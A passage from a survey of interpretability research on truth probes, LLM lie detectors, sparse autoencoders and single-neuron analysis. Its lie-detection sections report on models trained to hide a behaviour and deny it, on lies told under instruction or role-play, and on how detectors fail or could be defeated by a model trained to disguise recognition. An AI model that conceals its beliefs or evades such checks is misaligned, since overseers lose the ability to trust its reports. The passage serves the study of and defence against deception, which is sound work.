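Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of a question is consistent in this way, although Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would be. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. For a probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. The second term is also zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. No probe can have a lower loss, but this one answers "Yes" to "Are cats mammals?" because the question has 14 letters.

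The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe may be unable to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the result depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations, and the method does not guarantee that this feature will be the model's knowledge.

Their experiments show that contrast-consistent search can easily find a direction that tracks something other than truth. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The method's accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, each prompt said that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative,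 again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review.

A third version of the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the question being asked. Earlier examples in the prompt showed her giving wrong answers about companies, because she dislikes capitalism, and correct answers about everything else. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and the correct answer for other topics. They differed from the remaining probes only in their random starting values.

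Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer. Contrast-consistent search failed to find it, and the consistency rule seems to have contributed little even when the method worked. In the original tests, using the main direction of variation in the differences between paired activations scored 70.1% without any consistency rule.

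Farquhar and colleagues concede that the Alice probes might detect something simpler than an opinion, such as whether the word "positive" in her verdict matches the word at the end of the prompt. Their broader argument doesn't depend on what these probes detect. A model predicts internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. A flat-earther rejects the negation of what he believes about as consistently as an astronomer does, so adding more rules of logic would not single out the model's own view.

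### Negated facts and the geometry of truth

Labels stop a probe from relying on arbitrary features such as letter counts, which would get about half of the labelled examples wrong, but it can still rely on features that happen to correlate with truth in those examples. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's well-known probe, which is trained on labelled statements, using statements about animals, cities, inventions and similar topics. In LLaMA 30B, the probe correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, although it had not been trained on that topic.

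Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the facts, giving sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, so the probe was wrong more often than right. If it had ignored the negation, it would have scored about 18%, so part of what it had learned was probably whether the words belong together. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

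Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built their datasets to rule out explanations of this kind. They used fixed templates to write short, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger. They added the negation of each city and translation statement, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". They also built a dataset of text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token, to test whether a supposed truth direction actually separated probable from improbable text.

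Negated statements also help separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Among the negated translations, the correlation between a statement's probability and its truth was −0.89.

To decide where in the text to train their probes, the researchers ran LLaMA-2-13B on two prompts that differed in one city name, so that one ended in a true statement and the other in a false one. They then copied activations from the true statement's run into the false one's, one position and layer at a time. Copying the activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, shifted the model's output from FALSE towards TRUE, so they trained the probes there.

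In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish translations. The two sets of statements have little in common except that each statement is true or false, so a shared topic or phrasing cannot explain the transfer. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones. In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, while in the 70-billion model they separated along the same direction.

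To test whether the models use the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark showed them Spanish translations marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unmarked one. They added the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. A score of 0 means the verdict did not change, and 1 means the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones, or rejected true ones as confidently as false ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements, computed from statements about cities and their negations, scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. Directions from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, scored 0.33 and 0.52, although both methods classified the statements about equally well.

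One control weakens this result. A direction computed as the difference of means between likely and unlikely text detected truth poorly, but still scored 0.70 for making the model treat false statements as true. This may be because probability and truth correlate at 0.95 in the plain translations. The transfer between topics is therefore better evidence for a truth direction than the interventions are.

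### What would count as a model's belief

A direction that separates true statements from false ones could still represent something other than truth, such as what most people accept or what is easy to verify. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for treating such a representation as a belief, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees.

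The first requirement, accuracy, is that the reading be right on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs. Otherwise the model's beliefs would not help explain why it performs well. Coherence requires the reading to respect logic and meaning, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same result. Uniformity requires one direction, read in one way, to work across subjects. Use requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces its output.

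Contrast-consistent search selected a direction only for coherence, and a direction that tracks whether most Westerners believe a statement can be as coherent as one that tracks whether it is true. The probes that failed on negation had been trained only for accuracy. In Marks and Tegmark's 13-billion-parameter model, the direction is not uniform across types of statement, because it flips between "larger than" and "smaller than". The 70-billion-parameter model does better on uniformity, and the interventions are some evidence that the models use the direction.

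Some critics hold that a system built to predict the next word cannot have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's objective with the means it uses to achieve it. Natural selection rewards reproduction, yet it produced animals that keep track of many facts about their surroundings because doing so helps them reproduce. Whether language models do something similar is an empirical question. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, offers some behavioural evidence: larger models more often gave consistent answers to related questions. That consistency might or might not come from a coherent internal representation.

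A probe with two outputs must classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has no information about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that this kind of research rests on three flawed assumptions, and propose a probe with more than two classes.

### From true statements to lies

A lie is commonly defined as a false statement made by someone who believes it is false, so a lie detector needs both a truth probe and a theory of belief. Researchers generally use a proxy for belief. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

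The figure that drew most attention came from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, who reported in 2025 that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found an error in the code that set the probe's threshold (*Did you lie?*, 2026). With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. If 10 replies in 10,000 were deceptive, a detector that caught 73.2% of them with a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 7 and raise about 100 false alarms.

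Cooney and colleagues then compared four detectors:

- a probe of the Apollo design, trained on facts that follow an instruction to be honest or to deceive;
- a probe that reads the model's activation as it answers the follow-up question "did you lie?";
- a classifier that uses the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions;
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the model's written reasoning along with its reply.

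The four lie detectors were tested on 31 open models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using prompts that told or pressured the models to lie about trivia. The detectors were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed as honest. Guessing scores 0.5. All four detectors did better on more capable models.

Lie detection was less accurate when the lying came from training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One version, for example, assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the Apollo design, from 0.85 to 0.50 for the unrelated questions, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "did you lie?" probe.

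The probes failed for different reasons. When the researchers produced the gender secret with a prompt instead of training, the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so training seems to have hidden the signal from this probe. The other two probes did badly even with the prompt, which suggests that they had not generalised to this type of lie. The Apollo probe still scored the lie higher than the honest reply in about three-quarters of comparisons, so part of its problem was the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations.

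The judge did best on the trained models, at 0.82, but the selection of cases favoured it because Cooney and colleagues had kept only those in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. This filter was reasonable, since a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence automatically, and in neither case is it lying. The researchers found little evidence of a contrary belief in most earlier models of this kind. Their own models did better on an indirect test. When asked to translate a sentence into French, a model with the gender secret would choose feminine endings without being told to, and the Qwen 3.6 versions applied the assumed gender in 78% of new situations where it was relevant.

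Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that testing lie detectors is circular. Showing that a model believes something other than what it says already requires detecting a lie, so a test made up of verified lies contains only lies that some method can detect. They conclude that current detectors may be useful as one tool among several, but cannot support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has this goal" with 95% confidence.

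### Role-play, obedience and other confounders

Newer work studies the Alice problem through role-play. When a model plays a flat-earther, a probe might track the character's views or the model's usual ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They collected answers from three models playing 15 characters, including a medieval physician and an astrologer, and tested eight earlier probes on those answers.

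Most of the probes seemed to separate true answers from false ones, but they could have done this by telling the prompts apart, because every false answer came after a prompt that set up a character and every true answer came after the usual assistant prompt. The researchers therefore placed true and false answers after the same character prompt.

They also built three tests in which the false answer has a property that normally goes with truth. In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more probable. The persona test introduces a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express that belief. In the compliance test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

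These results are for Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 1 means the probe ranked every true answer above every false one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it ranked every false answer above every true one.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
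| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the table's last column, the four earlier probes largely ranked the answer that followed instructions as the true one. Developers train chat models both to follow instructions and to be honest, so the two normally go together, and the probes' training data did not separate them.

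The new probe is an ordinary linear probe trained on better examples. Von Klinski and colleagues used simple facts, their negations, and questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. In that last group, the true answer goes against the instruction and is improbable, so the probe can't rely on obedience or probability as a substitute for truth. It scored at least 0.900 on the role-play data in all three models. It meets the objections about negation and probable text, and largely meets the one about Alice.

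The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because the researchers chose the training data with those confounders in mind. The role-play result is more independent, although the true answer goes against the prompt in that test too. Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. The role-play data also contain only prompted falsehoods, so they don't show how the new probe would do on the trained lies that the other probes failed on.

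### Reading the answer a model withholds

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) tries to recover the answer that a model is withholding, whereas a lie detector normally just outputs a warning. It borrows the Concealed Information Test from forensic psychology. In that test, an examiner shows a suspect the real murder weapon among several decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it.

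Dingeto's version uses multiple-choice questions. To find the direction, Dingeto takes the questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each one, Dingeto records the activation at the last token of every option, then subtracts the average for the wrong options from the activation for the right one. The average of these differences is the recognition direction. On a new question, the option whose activation lies furthest along this direction counts as the one the model recognises.

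When eight models were instructed to give wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer correctly, this method identified the correct option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four options. On questions the models could not answer correctly, it scored only 0.28 to 0.40. The lower score addresses the objection, left open for most truth probes, that the direction responds to some sign of correctness in the wording of the options. If it did, it should work about as well on questions the models cannot answer.

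There is also some evidence that the model uses the direction. Adding it at a wrong option made Gemma 2 choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, though most answers did not change. Dingeto also warns that a model trained to disguise its recognition could defeat the method.

Some deception involves no false statement. A seller who is asked whether a car has been in an accident can truthfully reply that it passed its inspection last month. Even a perfect truth probe would classify that reply as true. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably mislead without making false statements.

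The newer probe studies also don't separate truth from accepted opinion. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements, von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions on which the assistant disagreed with the accepted answer, and Dingeto built the recognition direction from questions that the models answered correctly. In each case, a direction that tracks what informed people accept would have scored as well as one that tracks truth.

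Questions about popular misconceptions can partly test whether a probe tracks truth, because common opinion on them is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues tried one such set of questions on Chinchilla. Their label-free probes did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt asked for literal answers free of common myths, although a probe for the model's own view should not need that request. These questions also cannot separate truth from expert opinion, since the answer key comes from experts. That would require statements on which the model is right and the experts are wrong, and a way to confirm this.

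## Finding concepts without labels: sparse autoencoders and single neurons

A probe finds only the concept that its training examples describe, so someone must think of the concept first. If Claude represented an emotion that no human language has a word for, a search built on 171 emotion words would miss it. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limit by using a second network to break activations into parts without labels. Researchers then work out what each part responds to. The method dominated the search for concepts from 2023 until about 2025, when a run of poor results made many researchers doubt it. In 2026, several groups argued that people can read a model's own neurons directly, with no second network.

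### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first run the model on ordinary text and record a very large number of activations at one layer. The autoencoder has two parts. Its encoder converts an activation x into a list of strengths, one for each feature:

f_i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

Training sets the weights e_i and the offset b_i. Taking the maximum with zero turns a feature off completely whenever the rest of the formula is negative. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation. It multiplies each feature's direction d_i by its strength, adds up the results, and adds a constant c:

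x̂ = c + Σ f_i d_i

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. The directions all have length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

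Suppose activations have two numbers and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly by adding 3 times the first direction to 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or by using 5 times the third direction alone, with a penalty of 5λ. If activations like (3, 4) are common, training will favour giving them their own direction, even though a two-number space has room for only two directions at right angles. The autoencoder can therefore find more features than an activation has numbers, as it must if the superposition hypothesis is right.

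The result is a large set of unnamed directions, or features. To label one, a researcher collects the passages in which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. A language model usually writes the description, and another model tests it by predicting where the feature will be active in new text. This last step relies on human concepts, so a feature that tracks something unfamiliar may get no label, or the label of the nearest familiar idea.

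### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

Anthropic (2023) argued for the method in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used a one-layer model with 512 neurons. *The Story So Far*, a history for general readers, gives the example of a feature in that model that represented "God".

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The researchers trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Roughly two-thirds of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a large sample of text, which left about 12 million in use.

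The best-known feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and on photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of the model with this feature turned up, and it brought the bridge into answers on almost any subject.

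Other features were more abstract. One was active on coding mistakes in several programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Turning this feature up made Claude predict an error message for code that had no error, and turning it far down made Claude predict what faulty code would have printed without the fault.

The researchers also found features for secrecy, sycophancy, power-seeking, and lying. In one experiment, they told Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had. After they turned up a feature for internal conflict, it said that it could not deliberately forget the word. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into such features, because a model can represent lying without lying itself. For example, a deception feature may be active because Claude is processing a spy novel.

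The set of features was also incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. The missing 35% or so of the variation in the activations also matters. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimates that when researchers replace the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Much of what the model was using is evidently in the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

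### Poor results on practical tasks

Researchers hoped that autoencoder features would make better detectors than ordinary probes, because each feature was supposed to be a natural unit of the model. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by trying to detect users with harmful intent, including users who disguised their requests in ways the training data did not cover. A plain linear probe was nearly perfect, while probes restricted to autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar disguises.

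In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for conditions that might suit sparse autoencoders better, such as very few training examples or many wrong labels. Across 113 datasets, adding autoencoder features to the usual set of probing methods brought no consistent improvement. In the *AxBench* study (2025), prompting steered the model better than any method that altered activations, including those using autoencoders, and a difference of means detected concepts better than autoencoder features did. That result is disputed. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions a response paper whose title states that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

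The sparsity penalty is one reason for the weak detection. Suppose a text about a lion produces an activation with one unit along an "animal" direction and one unit along a "lion" direction, at right angles to each other. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single "lion" feature that points along both directions reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to make the "animal" feature active for most animals but inactive for lions. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this effect absorption in *A is for Absorption*, after finding that features for a word's first letter failed on particular words for no apparent reason. A "deception" feature might fail in the same way on scam emails if scam emails have their own feature.

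Repeated training runs also produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only about 30% of their features, so nobody can treat the output of one run as a list of the model's concepts. The other 70% may still be real. If the model has far more features than the autoencoder has room for, each run could find a different selection of them.

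Sparse autoencoders also find interpretable-looking features in networks with random weights, another example of the dead salmon problem. Some features in trained models clearly come from what the model has learned, but researchers often cannot use the scores they usually report, which are averaged over all features, to distinguish these from features that merely reflect the text.

*MIB*, a benchmark covering four tasks and five models, compared autoencoder features with the neurons they were meant to replace. It uses "neurons" to mean the individual numbers in an activation. Part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a variable that a task is known to require, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. A researcher takes the part of the activation that supposedly holds the position from a prompt where the answer is third, and copies it into a prompt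 where the answer is first. If the method has found the right part, the model should now choose the third option. Autoencoder features did no better than neurons on such tests. The most successful method was distributed alignment search, which uses examples of the desired switch to learn which directions to copy. Like a probe, it requires the researcher to specify the variable in advance.

### The case for autoencoders as a way to discover concepts

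Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend the method in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They accept most of the negative results but point out that nearly all come from studies that start with a known concept. A probe trained on examples of harmful requests ought to beat a feature that nobody selected for that purpose. The autoencoder should be more useful when researchers don't yet know which concept to look for.

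Several of the same researchers had tried this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). Among other questions, they asked why some online headlines attract more clicks than others. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each feature. They treated these descriptions as hypotheses and tested them on headlines they had set aside. Across three real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as earlier methods.

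Unstable features matter much less for work of this kind. A researcher who gets ten new hypotheses and confirms four of them has learned something, even if another run would have produced ten different ones. But the clicks provide a check from outside the network, and there may be no such check when the question is what a model represents internally. The results from random networks are then a more serious worry. The defence also does little to support the original hope of breaking a whole model down into features and seeing how they interact.

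The largest laboratories have partly changed their approach. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who found the "mine" and "yours" directions in Othello-GPT, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar move at Anthropic, away from fully decomposing models and towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

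### The return to single neurons

A neuron's output is one of the numbers in the middle of a feed-forward block, after the non-linear function and before the second matrix. Each neuron's output is multiplied by a fixed vector, and the result is added to the residual stream. In most current models the output can be positive or negative, so a neuron can push the stream in either of two opposite directions, which researchers call its poles.

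One can rotate the residual stream without changing what the model does, but the same is not true of the neurons. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1) and apply a function that sets negative numbers to zero, they output (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The individual neurons therefore matter to the computation in a way that other directions in the same space do not.

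Researchers gave up on reading concepts from single neurons because so many looked polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation became superposition, in which features overlap across the same neurons, so each neuron would help represent many concepts.

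*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two concepts, one as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the two directions are at right angles and there are only as many concepts as neurons, so something other than a shortage of neurons must have caused the mixing.

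In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the field's early evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to find the original examples. One was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape found in both.

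Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds. On the superposition account, smaller networks should instead pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

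For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's preliminary estimates are that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, around 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise when a neuron's original job expands into a related one. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end of this process could easily mistake the neuron's jobs for a random collection.

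In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) identify another way a neuron can look more mixed than it is. A neuron that is active for both the "lender" and "riverside" meanings of "bank" may be responding to the word itself. They compared neurons' responses to texts that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. Texts that shared only a word consistently produced more overlap than texts that shared only a meaning, and standard measures would count that overlap as superposition.

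The 90% figure depends a good deal on judgement, because Cammarata says it changes with the threshold for counting weak responses and with what one accepts as a single job for a neuron. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Both estimates can be right, because someone could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them together produce an answer. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the question. OpenAI discussed buying the company or working with it, and Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

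### What the November 2026 studies measured

In November, Goodfire published firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron outputs to zero on every token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so the model seems to rely mostly on a small share of these neurons for any one token.

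They then examined how many functions each neuron has. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, and grouped the cases that involved similar connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Some were polysemantic. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second use for "tornado".

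The last tests evaluated descriptions of neurons that AI agents wrote by experimenting on the model. Using only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a vague description such as "American places" would rule out most random text. In a harder test, the judge predicted the neuron's output at each token, and the researchers replaced the real outputs with these predictions. For strong outputs, the only ones measured, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

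inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number of them. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same post points out that Goodfire had left one expert untouched, the one that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together.

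The rising number does not contradict Cammarata's claim about what single neurons mean, since a larger model could have more neurons that are each perfectly clear. But it makes the result less useful in practice, because nobody can read 286,000 labels for each token. Researchers would still need some way to summarise them. inneratom-ai separately questions why neurons in experts respond to so few different tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. It is unknown whether this also applies to Goodfire's model.

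Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, the neuron adds "John". It looks polysemantic when judged only by its inputs, and an automatic description based on the texts that activate it does not mention the name.

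Shone and Dunlap read what a neuron adds using the Jacobian lens, which converts directions inside the model into ranked lists of tokens. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally had something to do with the fact.

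The 1% figure is the most direct evidence against superposition in neurons, but it depends on the lens. Because the lens produces lists of tokens, it will tend to miss any concept that no token expresses. A neuron could add "John" along with such a concept and still pass as having a single meaning. The standard is also more lenient than it may sound, because John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John the Apostle have little in common apart from a name.

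Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness they share with autoencoder features. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had secretly trained into a model. They also need no training of their own, so they take less compute than an autoencoder.

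### What would decide between the two views

Part of the disagreement is over what it means for a unit to have one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five standards that researchers use: the unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a concept, it has a short description, it plays one causal role, or nobody can split it into smaller parts. The "John" neuron doesn't respond to a coherent set of inputs, but it arguably plays one causal role. Cammarata's estimate of 90% and the low scores from 2023 come from different standards and different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much neurons have changed.

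The two views also predict different results if the same model is retrained from new random starting values. If superposition is why neurons mix concepts, the mix should be largely arbitrary, because many combinations would work equally well. The retrained model should then pair Colorado with something other than tornadoes. If neurons grow from one use into related ones, as Cammarata thinks, the same kinds of pairing should recur. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", which fits the second view, but a single example is weak evidence.

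Researchers could also examine weak outputs, where faint traces of other features should appear if the model uses superposition. Goodfire's descriptions work best for strong outputs, and its first test deletes the weak ones. The 2.9% rise in error might come from losing a little noise or from losing thousands of rare concepts that each matter on very few tokens. Bushnaq's argument about autoencoders also applies here, since a small rise in error can undo a large amount of training. Researchers could find out which was lost by measuring the damage separately on rare facts.

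A fair comparison would also use the same model and the same number of active units for both methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that explaining a model's behaviour takes about as few active neurons as autoencoder features, and they traced the behaviour on one task to about 100 neurons. Together with *MIB*, this weakens the main reason for training autoencoders, which was that neurons mixed too many concepts to be useful.

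There is some evidence on the other side. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet had no neuron whose activity correlated with theirs above 0.3. This would be surprising if both methods found the same units, though a broad feature for cars could also correspond to many neurons for particular cars. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, the main directions of variation give better explanations than neurons do. However, AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata argues that designs from that period were messier than modern ones.

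Each side may be right about a different part of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. One of her reasons is that superposition is much more necessary in the residual stream. Llama-3-8B has about 459,000 neurons across its 32 layers, and all of them write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, so their vectors have to overlap. Another is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet were a reasonable tool for the residual stream, but it was a mistake to assume that the neurons needed such a tool too.

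### Whether the named units are real

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) object to both programmes in *Reify This*. They argue that interpretability researchers engage in reification, treating an abstraction as if it were a concrete thing, when they speak of a model's "internal representations". They compare this to the early history of IQ. The psychologists Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt used factor analysis, which condenses the correlations among many measurements into a few underlying quantities, or factors, and took the main factor behind people's test scores to be intelligence itself.

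The biologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that factor analysis will produce a factor from any set of numbers. Weatherby and colleagues give the example of combining data on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews, which would still produce one. The choice of factors is also partly arbitrary. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone rotated the axes for the kind of data that had yielded a single general intelligence and got several separate mental abilities that fit the data equally well.

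Sparse autoencoders are a close parallel. They find features in random networks as readily as in trained ones, and training one again from a new random start produces a different set of features. A person who reads the twenty passages that most activate a feature will nearly always find a name for it. Weatherby and colleagues also note that researchers at different laboratories still disagree about what internal representations are and how to find them.

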